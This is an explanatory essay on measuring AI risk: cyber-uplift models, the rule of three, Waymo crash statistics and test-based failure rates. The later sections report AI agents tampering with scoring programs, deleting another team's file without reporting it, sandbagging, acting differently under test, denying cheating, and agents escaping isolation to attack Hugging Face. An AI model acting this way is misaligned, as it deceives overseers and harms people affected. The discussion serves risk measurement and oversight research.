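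Experts find small pieces easier to estimate, and a detailed model shows defenders where attacks tend to fail. But Murray and colleagues warn that experts who estimate small pieces may each picture a different attack, so the combined result describes no real one. A detailed model can also leave out attack routes that nobody thought of. Modelers often add a "leak" term to account for these routes, like Kaplan and Garrick's category "other". SaferAI's team sets this term to zero for simplicity, so its estimate of attackers' chance of success is too low if they have routes that the model lacks.

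In the baseline, attackers get no useful help from AI. The team took its figures from security companies, government agencies and case studies, mostly from the previous two or three years. These data are poor because attackers publish little and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, so a specialist reviewed each scenario.

In one review, the team tested the specialist by altering three of the twelve probabilities and the written reasons for them. They warned him that some values might be false, and he disputed all three. Murray and colleagues take this as a sign that the review works, but his objections were mild. The team had raised one probability from 50% to 85%, and he called it "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. He might well have accepted a figure that was wrong by ten percentage points. The team's notes describe the source material for all three estimates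 as weak.

### From benchmark scores to uplift

Direct measurements of how AI changes real attacks are scarce, and for future models there are none. The team therefore used key risk indicators, in this case scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). It examined 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and the fastest human team's time on each puzzle is a rough measure of its difficulty. BountyBench uses real software flaws reported through companies' reward programmes. It has no good measure of difficulty, so the team had a language model rank the tasks by difficulty and a specialist check part of the ranking.

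Experts then estimate each factor at several levels of AI ability. For each level, they assume that a particular benchmark task is the hardest one an AI model can reliably solve. They give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, and say how confident they are that the true value lies within that range. The team skips factors that were already at 85% or more without AI, since AI could hardly raise them further.

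Nine of the 43 specialists the team approached did this for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. (Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) The model had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each specialist made 50 estimates, discussed them with the others and then made them all again. This took too long to repeat for every scenario. For the other eight, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to simulate five security experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values. The team also used Claude on the ransomware scenario, where its estimates implied a much smaller increase in risk than the specialists' estimates did.

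The experts' task assumes that a model which can solve a hard problem can also solve all the easier ones, but this isn't always true of real models. The best agent on BountyBench at the time solved five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st on the team's list of 47, ordered from easiest to hardest. To get a single level, the team added these positions, which came to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and those from 1 to 15 to 120, so the team treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. The agent had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones. Murray and colleagues call the procedure imperfect. Because of it, the experts' estimates describe an imaginary model with about the same total score as the real one but different abilities.

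### From estimates to a distribution

The team fits a curve to each expert's three values and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run uses one randomly chosen expert's curves, and the results together form a distribution of expected damage.

In the invented example, suppose the experts are 90% sure that each of the first three factors is within a factor of two of its value in the table, and that the damage per success is within a factor of three. If the errors are independent and follow the same kind of curve as in the hospital simulation, the expected damage with AI has a median of $29.7 million and a 90% range from about $6 million to $150 million. The average is higher than the median, at $48 million, because a few very high results pull it up. The probability that the expected damage exceeds $100 million is 11%, compared with 1.6% without AI. AI therefore multiplies the median by two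 and a half and the probability of exceeding $100 million by about seven, and the increase in probability is more informative for a regulator with a $100 million limit.

This 11% reflects how unsure the experts are about the *average* damage per year, and does not include how much damage varies from year to year. For example, if an attack on a power grid happens once in ten years on average and costs $1 billion, the average damage is $100 million a year. If the experts were certain of that average, the simulated distribution would be a single spike at $100 million, even though about nine years in ten would cost nothing and one would cost $1 billion.

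Murray and colleagues say that the method can support claims such as "X% probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages", but the simulation gives the probability that average annual damages exceed $Y. Estimating the probability that damages in a single year exceed $Y would require a second simulation inside the first, to draw the number of successful attacks and the cost of each. They mention this option but leave it out for simplicity. They also acknowledge that the method probably underestimates the total risk when rare, extreme losses make up much of it, and recommend modelling those losses separately.

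### Nine cyberattack scenarios

The table lists the nine scenarios and the estimated effect of the best AI available in October 2025. At that time, the top scores the team used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

| Scenario | Attackers | Target | Estimated change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud by email | One amateur | Small and medium-sized firms | Largest rise |
| Data theft and extortion | One to three people | Small and medium-sized holders of valuable data | Rise |
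| Sale of stolen access | One to three people | Small and medium-sized firms | Rise |
| Disruption of online services | About ten professionals | Banks, shops, telecom and internet companies | Rise |
| Ransomware | About ten professionals | Small and medium-sized firms | Rise |
| Ransomware | About ten professionals | Large companies | Apparent fall |
| Sabotage | A leading state-level group | A regional electricity company | Rise |
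| Sabotage | A leading state-level group | A major electricity company | Rise |
| Espionage | A top-priority unit of a leading state | A large defence contractor | Apparent fall |

The team also estimated the risk from an AI model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. These estimates were significantly higher again, and the distributions were wider in almost every scenario. AI did not consistently help amateurs more than experts, or the reverse. None of the four factors was the main cause of the increase in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker was not the main cause in any. According to the simulated experts' responses, the risk of getting caught and a lack of equipment would limit how often people attack.

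The largest rise is for email fraud, but it rests on some of the weakest evidence. The simulated experts attributed the rise to AI's ability to write personal messages and gather information about victims. Neither benchmark measures how well a model persuades people, so they had to infer that ability from its performance on puzzles and software flaws.

### Why two risks appeared to fall

It would be odd if AI reduced the damage that skilled attackers do, since they can stop using it if it doesn't help. Murray and colleagues give two explanations for the apparent falls in espionage and in ransomware attacks on large companies. First, the simulated experts expected the AI tools of that time to mislead and hinder skilled attackers. Second, their ranges were much narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, even though they had seen them.

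Narrower ranges can lower the result even if every best guess goes up. For quantities such as damage, the team uses a curve called the PERT distribution, whose mean depends on the lowest possible value $a$, the most likely value $m$ and the highest possible value $b$:

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

In an invented baseline, damage from an attack is most likely to be $200,000 but could be anywhere from $50,000 to $1.5 million, with a mean of about $392,000. A simulated expert then raises the most likely value to $220,000 but narrows the range to between $150,000 and $400,000, which lowers the mean to about $238,000. The expert thinks AI makes a typical attack 10% worse, but the modelled mean falls by 39% because the expert's range leaves out attacks that cause more than $400,000 in damage.

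This problem also affects scenarios in which the total rose. In the scenarios for data theft, stolen access and disruption of services, some factors fell but increases in other factors outweighed the decreases, so the true increases in the total may be larger than estimated. SaferAI could reduce the problem by having the same people estimate each factor with and without AI, so that they would have to explain why the expensive attacks had disappeared.

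Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, which they published so that other experts could identify points of disagreement. They think the results may still help set priorities. I would be cautious even about using them to prioritize between scenarios, because narrow ranges distort some scenarios more than others. Comparing the two levels of AI within a scenario is safer, since the same estimators supplied both sets of numbers.

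### The choice of baseline

SaferAI compares attackers who use AI with attackers who get no benefit from it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that AI developers use various other baselines, and warns that a moving baseline can hide a growing total. For example, if five successive models each increase the damage by 10% over the previous one, each increase looks small, but the total is 61%. A fixed baseline without AI would show the whole increase.

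The estimate also depends on which attacks AI is assumed to improve. In SaferAI's models, all attackers use AI. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which estimates the effect of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, applies the success rate with AI only to the extra attempts that AI makes possible. In the invented example, there are 600 extra attempts a year. At a 7.5% success rate and $220,000 per successful attack, they add $9.9 million in harm a year, compared with $17.7 million if every attacker benefits from AI.

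*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* then compares the extra damage with a reference level of $1 billion a year. For baseline losses of $100 billion, $500 billion and $1 trillion, AI would reach that level by increasing losses by 1%, 0.2% and 0.1% respectively. The same percentage increase could therefore be acceptable or unacceptable depending on the baseline, which is uncertain by a factor of ten.

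Multiplying a baseline cannot estimate the risk of an attack that nobody attempts today, because any multiple of zero is zero. Murray and colleagues say that such attacks need a different kind of model. In their nine models, they also assume that attackers can get round an AI model's safeguards and that defenders do not improve their defences in response. Both assumptions raise the estimates. The team could replace the assumption about safeguards with a fifth factor, the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted use of the AI, and expects this factor to matter more as safeguards improve.

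### A network that ends in a threshold

A month after SaferAI's papers, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposed calculating a different result. It described a Bayesian network whose final variable is a risk threshold, with states such as "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable". The network would give the probability of each state and update it as evidence arrived.

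A small invented network shows how this works. It has two causes: whether AI can write convincing fraudulent emails, and whether email filters fail to stop them. Experts put the probability of intolerable risk at 40% if both are true, 10% if only one is true and 2% if neither is. They also think there is a 50% chance that AI can write such emails and a 30% chance that the filters fail. The probability of intolerable risk is then

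$$0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 + (0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.3) \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.02 = 0.117$$

or about 12%. If a test then shows that AI can write convincing emails, the probability rises to 19%. If companies later report that their filters are failing, it rises to 40%.

Experts' opinions can enter such a network as if they were a small amount of data. An expert's low-confidence estimate of a 20% probability might count as ten imaginary cases with two successes. If investigators then find three successes in five real cases, the estimate becomes 5 out of 15, or 33%. A more confident estimate would count as more imaginary cases, so the same evidence would change it less.

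Jackson and colleagues sketch a network for fraudulent email that connects variables such as AI's command of language and the quality of email filters to whether an employee opens a malicious message. They do not supply a working set of probabilities, but some of the evidence they collect could fill in parts of the network. In one experiment, 54% of recipients clicked on links in messages that AI had prepared automatically, compared with 12% for ordinary fraudulent messages. Messages from human experts did as well as the AI messages. Other figures are harder to use. An industry group counted about 275,000 attacks of this kind in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025, but the increase alone does not show how much AI contributed.

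To get from an opened email to an intolerable risk, the network would also need variables for what the attacker does next and how much it costs, as well as a definition of "intolerable". The sample threshold includes a "rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape", and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that it keeps some of the vagueness they criticise in companies' thresholds. A 19% probability of intolerable risk has no clear meaning until people agree on which events would count.

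The two approaches have more in common than this suggests. SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, and the team uses Monte Carlo simulation only to calculate the results. Jackson and colleagues object that Monte Carlo simulation typically needs established historical data, but SaferAI ran it largely on expert estimates. Jackson and colleagues also conclude that no standard method yet exists for turning test results into probabilities. SaferAI's fifth step is an attempt at one, so its estimates could fill in part of a threshold network. The approaches differ mainly in what they represent.

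| | Murray and colleagues | Jackson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Distribution of average damage per year, in dollars | Probability of each level of risk |
| Number and cost of attacks | Separate factors | Further variables, if someone adds them |
| Defences | Fixed | Variables that can change |
| Reasoning from an outcome back to its causes | Not possible in general | Possible |
| Shared causes of success | Not separate variables in the nine models | Variables with arrows to each step they affect |
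| Completed estimates | Nine scenarios | Illustration only |

### When steps succeed or fail together

Suppose an attack has ten steps and each succeeds 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds with probability $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.11. If they always succeed or fail together, perhaps because everything depends on whether a company has installed one update, the probability is 0.8. The estimates for the individual steps are the same in both cases, but the expected damage differs by a factor of more than seven. This difference is much larger than the effect of AI in the invented example.

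SaferAI's team handles this the same way as in the hospital's event tree, by asking experts to estimate the probability of each step assuming the previous step succeeded. If the ten steps always succeed or fail together, a careful expert gives 80% for the first step and 100% for each of the others, which multiply to the correct answer, 80%. But experts then have to work out what the earlier successes reveal about the attacker and the target.

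The chance that a multi-step attack succeeds is hard to estimate because the steps may not be independent. For example, if half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 30% of the time, the average success rate for each step is 60%. An expert who treated ten steps as independent would put the chance of a successful attack at 0.6%. The true figure is 17%, nearly all of it from skilled attackers. Anyone who gets through the first few steps is probably skilled, so the chance of passing each later step is close to 90%.

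Murray and colleagues argue that experts need only consider the previous step, because a failure at any step ends the attack. This is right if experts take "the previous step succeeded" to mean that the attacker has passed every step so far. An expert who considered only the previous step by itself would give 60% for the first step and 75% for each of the other nine, which multiply to 4.5%, about a quarter of the true figure. SaferAI reduces the problem by limiting each estimate to one class of attacker and one level of AI, which removes some of the differences in skill.

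In the kind of network Jackson and colleagues propose, skill would be a variable with an arrow to every step. Experts would then answer easier questions, such as how often a skilled attacker passes step six, and the network would calculate the 17%. This would require more estimates, though. Ten independent steps need ten probabilities, while ten steps with separate probabilities for skilled and unskilled attackers need twenty, plus the proportion of attackers who are skilled. If a step depended on four variables with three states each, experts would have to consider 81 combinations for that step alone. The network would also leave out any shared cause that nobody had thought to include.

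Murray and colleagues say their method could include common causes in this way or use copulas, mathematical functions that link several distributions without changing any of them individually. They left both out of the cyber models for simplicity, so the models do not account for the likelihood that more people will attempt an attack if it succeeds more often. Suppose the chance of success is equally likely to be 5% or 10%, and that 100 people would try at 5% but 200 would try at 10%. If each person tries once, the average number of successes is 12.5. A model that treats the two factors as independent gives 11.25, which is only a little lower, but the gap would grow if attackers responded more strongly.

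The simulation does preserve one kind of dependence, because each run uses a single expert's estimates. Suppose one expert gives every step a 60% chance of success and another gives every step 90%. Their estimates imply that a ten-step attack succeeds 0.6% and 35% of the time, respectively, so the average over many runs is about 18%. Averaging their estimates for each step first would give 75% a step and only 5.6% for the attack. It would also hide that the two experts' estimates of the attack's chance of success differ by a factor of more than fifty.

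Benchmark scores will understate a model's abilities if testers do not try hard enough to bring them out, or if the model deliberately underperforms. The estimated uplift will then be too low in all nine scenarios, and adding more scenarios will not average the error away. None of the nine risk models includes this possibility, but Murray and colleagues expect it to influence the results more than any other input once one does.

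## Which AI risks can be measured from operating experience and tests?

SaferAI's team relied on expert estimates because nobody has good counts of how often AI-assisted attacks succeed. Other AI failures happen often enough to count. To measure the risk of these failures, an assessor has to define a failure, count the failures, divide by the exposure (the amount of use that produced them, such as miles driven or prescriptions drafted) and compare the result with a reference rate.

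The hospital could get its rate of dangerous drafts this way and compare it with the rate for doctors who write their own prescriptions. Because of chance, a count of ten in one year could plausibly come from a long-run average of anywhere from about 5 to 18 a year. But the estimate doesn't depend on expert guesses, and another team with the same records should get almost the same answer.

### The rule of three

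A record without failures still leaves room for some risk. Suppose that each use of a system fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ uses in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians commonly set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

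The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ almost equals $-p$ when $p$ is small. The result is called the rule of three. After $n$ uses without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. If the true rate were higher, $n$ uses would pass without a failure less than 5% of the time.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the exact version of this formula in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which matches the report's answer. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and a single death would mean driving further.

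| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Rate to within 20% of its true value | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate below human drivers', if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million |

They concluded that nobody could demonstrate the safety of driverless cars by test-driving alone before putting them on sale.

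### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since driven about as far as the first figure in that table. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271 million miles without a driver. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports Waymo's finding that they were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. Waymo described this as an 82% reduction, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These two figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. With that many crashes, random variation in Waymo's count has little effect and would put the true reduction between about 79% and 85%.

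The reference rate is a bigger source of uncertainty. Waymo's figures imply that people have 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. The national rate in *Driving to Safety* was 0.77 reported injuries per million miles, hardly more than the 0.68 injury crashes per million miles of Waymo's own cars. The national rate is a less fair comparison, because it includes long highway trips, on which crashes are rarer per mile, and leaves out unreported injuries. It also counts the injuries in a two-car collision once but includes the miles of both cars. Waymo takes its human rate from crash records for the places where its cars drive and adjusts it for unreported injuries, so the 82% reduction in injury crashes depends on those adjustments. They would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. If the human rate were half what Waymo assumes, its cars would still have had 64% fewer injury crashes.

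Waymo has an interest in the outcome, so an outside study is useful. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined about 50 million of Waymo's miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objected that crash data are easy to get for human drivers but much harder to sort through for driverless cars. An average over several cities can also hide a worse result in one of them, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identified Austin as an exception.

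The right comparison group also depends on the decision. Kalra and Paddock note that alcohol is involved in 41% of fatal crashes. A city that wants to know whether robotaxis will reduce injuries on its streets should compare them with all its drivers, including drunk ones. But a sober passenger choosing between a robotaxi and her own car should compare it with sober drivers, who crash less often.

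### Deaths are a different matter

Waymo has driven far enough to pass all three tests in the table for injuries, but none for deaths. At the 2013 national rate, there would be about three deaths in the 271 million miles Waymo has driven. Even if Waymo's cars had been in no fatal crashes, the rule of three would put the upper bound on their death rate at 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost the same as the human average. To show a death rate below a fifth of the human rate, they would have to drive about 1.4 billion miles without a death.

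The count also depends on how a failure is defined. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. This is a failure if the definition is "a fatal crash involving a Waymo", but not if it is "a death the Waymo caused". With one failure, the upper bound is about $4.7/n$, or 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles. Either definition can work, as long as the assessor applies the same one to human drivers.

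Injuries give some indirect evidence about deaths. Waymo says its cars are in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026). If deaths usually fall along with serious injuries, Waymo's cars probably kill far fewer people than human drivers do. But the rule of three assumes that failures are independent. Unlike human drivers, cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake at once, so a bad update could cause many crashes in a day, even after years of good results. Common causes of this sort also made reactor accidents hard to predict.

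### Three thousand clean runs

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 test conversations with a chatbot and finds no dangerous answers. The upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At that rate, there could be up to a million dangerous answers in a billion uses, and the most popular chatbots handle that many uses in less than a day. To lower the bound to ten in a billion, the developer would need 300 million test conversations with no dangerous answers, and a way to check them all.

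Failures are harder to detect in language models than in cars. A car crash is usually obvious, but Jackson and colleagues point out that language models can fail in ways that mask the error. If an automatic checker recognises only half of the dangerous answers, then after 3,000 runs with no detected failures, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers is 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

Some users also try to make the model fail, and their success depends on skill. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the security startup Gray Swan, reports on one of the company's public contests, in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get AI models to break their rules. Of those attempts, 2.8% succeeded. If every attempt had the same 2.8% chance, 94% of the people who made a hundred attempts would have succeeded at least once. The average contestant made more than 1,200 attempts, yet only about a quarter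 of contestants succeeded. Many people may have given up early, but the gap suggests that a minority of skilled attackers found most of the failures. A test with unskilled attackers could therefore make a model look much safer than it is.

In a November 2026 contest, 0.3% of attempts to break the most resistant model succeeded. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

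### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A test that records only passes and failures leaves out how likely a failure was. A language model picks each word at random according to probabilities that its developer can read, so a prompt that got a safe answer may still have had, say, a one in 10,000 chance of getting a dangerous one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) calls this chance the elicitation probability. It uses the highest elicitation probabilities from a small test to forecast the highest ones among many more prompts. An earlier method, by Wu and Hilton, estimated the chance of one specific word or word fragment.

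The forecast uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of river levels. If a prompt's elicitation probability is $10^{-k}$, a smaller $k$ means a more dangerous prompt. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 prompts, ten have a $k$ below 8 and one has a $k$ below 4. Halving the threshold from 8 to 4 therefore makes such prompts ten times rarer, and the developer assumes that each further halving does the same.

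| Chance of a dangerous answer | $k$ below | Share of prompts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 million | 8 | 1 in 100 | Test |
| More than 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 1,000 | Test |
| More than 1 in 100 | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | Forecast |
| More than 1 in 10 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | Forecast |

Adding up the whole curve gives about 5,700 dangerous answers in a billion uses. If the developer had recorded only 1,000 passes, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of three million. The lower figure comes from the assumption about the pattern. About four-fifths of the predicted failures come from prompts with more than a 1% chance of a dangerous answer, and a test of 1,000 prompts has only a one in ten chance of including any of them.

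Researchers can check the assumption by running more prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* predicted failures, including help with dangerous chemistry, across up to a thousand times as many prompts as the initial test. The method is one of the few in AI risk assessment whose predictions about rare events have been tested. In the invented example, a thousandfold increase would go from a thousand prompts to a million, well short of a billion. The forecast also assumes that future prompts resemble the tested ones. If someone publishes a new trick for getting past a model's refusals, thousands of people may use prompts unlike any in the test.

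### What Gray Swan's cheating rates describe

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, also measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks, such as by tampering with the program that scores their work or crossing a boundary they should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

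The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. The rate was 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 8.0% to 19.5% for Google's Gemini 4 models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too large to be chance. The order of models with similar rates is less certain, since the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

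These rates describe 25 scenarios that Gray Swan's researchers wrote. The company calls them "ordinary tasks", but they aren't a random sample of the work people give to agents. Repeating a scenario shows how consistently a model behaves in it, but not how the model behaves in other scenarios. Even if the 25 were a random sample and a model never cheated in any of them, the 95% upper bound on the share of scenarios in which it cheats would be about 12%, by the rule of three.

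To estimate a rate in actual use, an assessor also needs to know how often real tasks offer a tempting shortcut. An agent that takes 4.1% of such shortcuts would cheat on about 0.8% of its tasks if one task in five offers one, but on about 0.08% if one in fifty does. Gray Swan sensibly keeps its scenarios private so that they stay out of training data, but this prevents outsiders from judging how typical they are. The company pays for its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, although it also sells private tests to AI developers.

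Other studies show how much the setting matters. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. Cheating accounted for 37.1% of the passes, compared with 0.3% and 3.4% in two earlier audits. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on teams of agents that could see each other's work.

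| Setting | Cheating rate | Share of |
|---|---|---|
| NIST audit of Cybench | 0.3% | All logs |
| Meerkat audit | 3.4% | Successful runs |
| Dreadnode, no instruction against cheating | 37.1% | Successful runs |
| Vaid, first round, before any teammate has submitted work | 33% | Agents |
| Vaid, after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% | Agents |

Only some of the spread comes from differences in denominators, models and tasks. When Dreadnode gave the same models the same tasks with stricter instructions, the share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. A model's cheating rate therefore depends on the combination of task, instructions and company.

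Vaid's results also undermine any calculation that treats agents as independent. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An assessor who tested the agents one at a time would miss this. Faisal recounts that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a security test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. Some of them escaped their offline environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The failure rate depends heavily on whether this counts as one failure or 1,200, much as the rate of nuclear meltdowns depends on whether Fukushima counts as one or three.

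Assessors can't rely on a model's own account of whether it cheated. Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks and found that all five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

### When a test stops predicting use

Running more tests does not correct for a model behaving differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those. Of 3,000 runs without a failure, only the 30 it does not recognise as tests show how it would behave in real use. The upper bound on its failure rate in real use is therefore 10%, rather than the 0.1% it would be if all 3,000 runs counted. The assessor can't calculate this bound without knowing how many tests the model recognised.

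NIST warns that models may also have learned in training to exploit loopholes in their tasks, and that evaluators increasingly need to check for this. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, applies this concern to the risk that AI escapes human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but she finds it hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game the benchmarks. She says there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. If she is right, a low failure rate on such a benchmark is weak evidence that the risk is low, even if it comes from many runs.

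A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so developers also look for evidence closer to real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment and adversarial audits alongside fixed tests. Monitoring real work largely avoids the recognition problem, but it finds failures only after they have happened.

Models also change faster than evidence about them builds up. In Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. A company that kept using the old model's figure would overestimate the new model's rate more than threefold. The next update could instead raise the rate, and the old figure would then be too low. Waymo has the same problem because its 271 million miles include many versions of its software. The safest approach is to restart the count after each major update,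 but a model may not stay in use long enough for anyone to measure its rare failures.

Even an unchanged model may pass a task once and fail it the next time. Kelly and colleagues (2026) at Google built *Humanity's First Exam* from 544 questions that people find easy and that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of the 18 models they tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a question counted only if the model answered it and its close variants correctly on every try. The models therefore went wrong at least once on about one question in seven, rather than always failing the same 3%.

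A buyer who tries a system once on each kind of task can miss errors that occur only sometimes. The hospital might test its software on a hundred types of prescription, see 97 correct drafts and arrange extra checks for the other three. If the software behaved like the models in the exam, about eleven of the 97 types that passed would sometimes go wrong, and the hospital wouldn't know which. But the exam's error rates don't describe ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had already failed.

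### Incidents without a denominator

User reports avoid the artificial conditions of a test. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is a searchable collection of 3,607 incidents in which people said that an AI agent had misbehaved. The project gathered them from public posts and used a language model to classify them. It labels 622 as destructive actions and rates 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The project describes the entries as unverified reports.

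Such a collection can reveal hazards missing from an assessor's list, but it can't give a failure rate because nobody knows how many tasks the agents performed or how many incidents went unreported. The 121 severe incidents would imply a rate of about one in 80,000 if they came from ten million agent tasks, but about one in eight million if they came from a billion. The share of severe incidents, 3.4%, may be too high because people are more likely to post about a deleted database than a minor annoyance, or too low because companies have reasons to keep serious failures quiet.

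A rising number of AI incident reports can reflect greater risk, more use or more willingness to report. If reports double in a year while use triples, each task has become safer, unless people have also become less inclined to report. Rates are easier to calculate for cars because odometers record how far they travel and American regulators require companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Laws such as California's SB 53 will produce more reports of serious AI incidents, but regulators could calculate rates only if developers also disclosed how much people used each model and for what.

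### Trials of uplift

A controlled trial can measure how much AI raises the chance that an attempt succeeds, which is one factor in a risk model. Researchers assign volunteers at random to two groups, give only one group an AI model, and compare how well the groups do. Without random assignment, the result could be misleading if, for example, more skilled people were keener to use AI.

Two trials of biological uplift in 2025 gave very different results. Anthropic had volunteers write plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) instead gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that stood in for steps in producing a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the central sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6%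 of those with only the internet.

Writing a good plan and carrying out laboratory work are different skills, so both results could be right. The second trial was also too small to rule out a substantial effect, because only about four people in one group and five in the other completed the sequence. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.7 to 2.6. A trial would need about 700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6% to 12%.

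SaferAI's team could use a measured ratio like this instead of an expert's guess for one step of an attack, and enter the range of 0.7 to 2.6 directly into the simulation. But the ratio would still come from volunteers who had a few weeks and no intention of hurting anyone, and better models had replaced the ones tested by the time the results came out. A trial also can't show how many people will attempt an attack, because researchers can't randomly assign AI access to criminals.

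## Would a second team reach the same result?

When an assessor can't count a factor or measure it in a trial, somebody has to estimate it. A second team that asks different people may get a different answer, as the teams in the ammonia exercise did.

A second team can repeat an assessment in three ways. It can rerun the first team's calculation on the same inputs, follow the same method but recruit its own experts, or answer the same question with its own method. Agreement is easiest to reach in a rerun, but it is most informative when the methods differ.

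### Rerunning the calculation

A rerun requires the first team's inputs and code. Monte Carlo simulation uses random draws, so two runs never match exactly, but the gap shrinks with more draws. In the invented cyberattack example with an average of $48 million, a simulation with 10,000 draws would usually land within about $1.2 million of that figure. A much larger gap would suggest a mistake or an undocumented step. A rerun can't reveal a bad input, because both runs use it.

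Simulated experts make even this step harder. SaferAI's team ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a setting that deliberately varies its answers, and outsiders can no longer repeat the run once Anthropic retires the model. Murray and colleagues did check the answers for consistency by describing the same AI systems by their scores on one benchmark and then on the other. The two sets of uplift estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points.

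### Nine experts on ransomware

SaferAI approached 43 specialists for its one study with human participants, on ransomware attacks against small firms, and nine made estimates. In the first of two rounds, each specialist worked alone and gave a range and a best guess for each factor. Experienced forecasters then led an online discussion of the main disagreements. Afterwards, the specialists revised their estimates alone and did not have to reach a consensus.

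Murray and colleagues found that the experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. If a step already succeeds half the time, an expert can at most double that rate, but an estimate of the number of attackers has no such limit.

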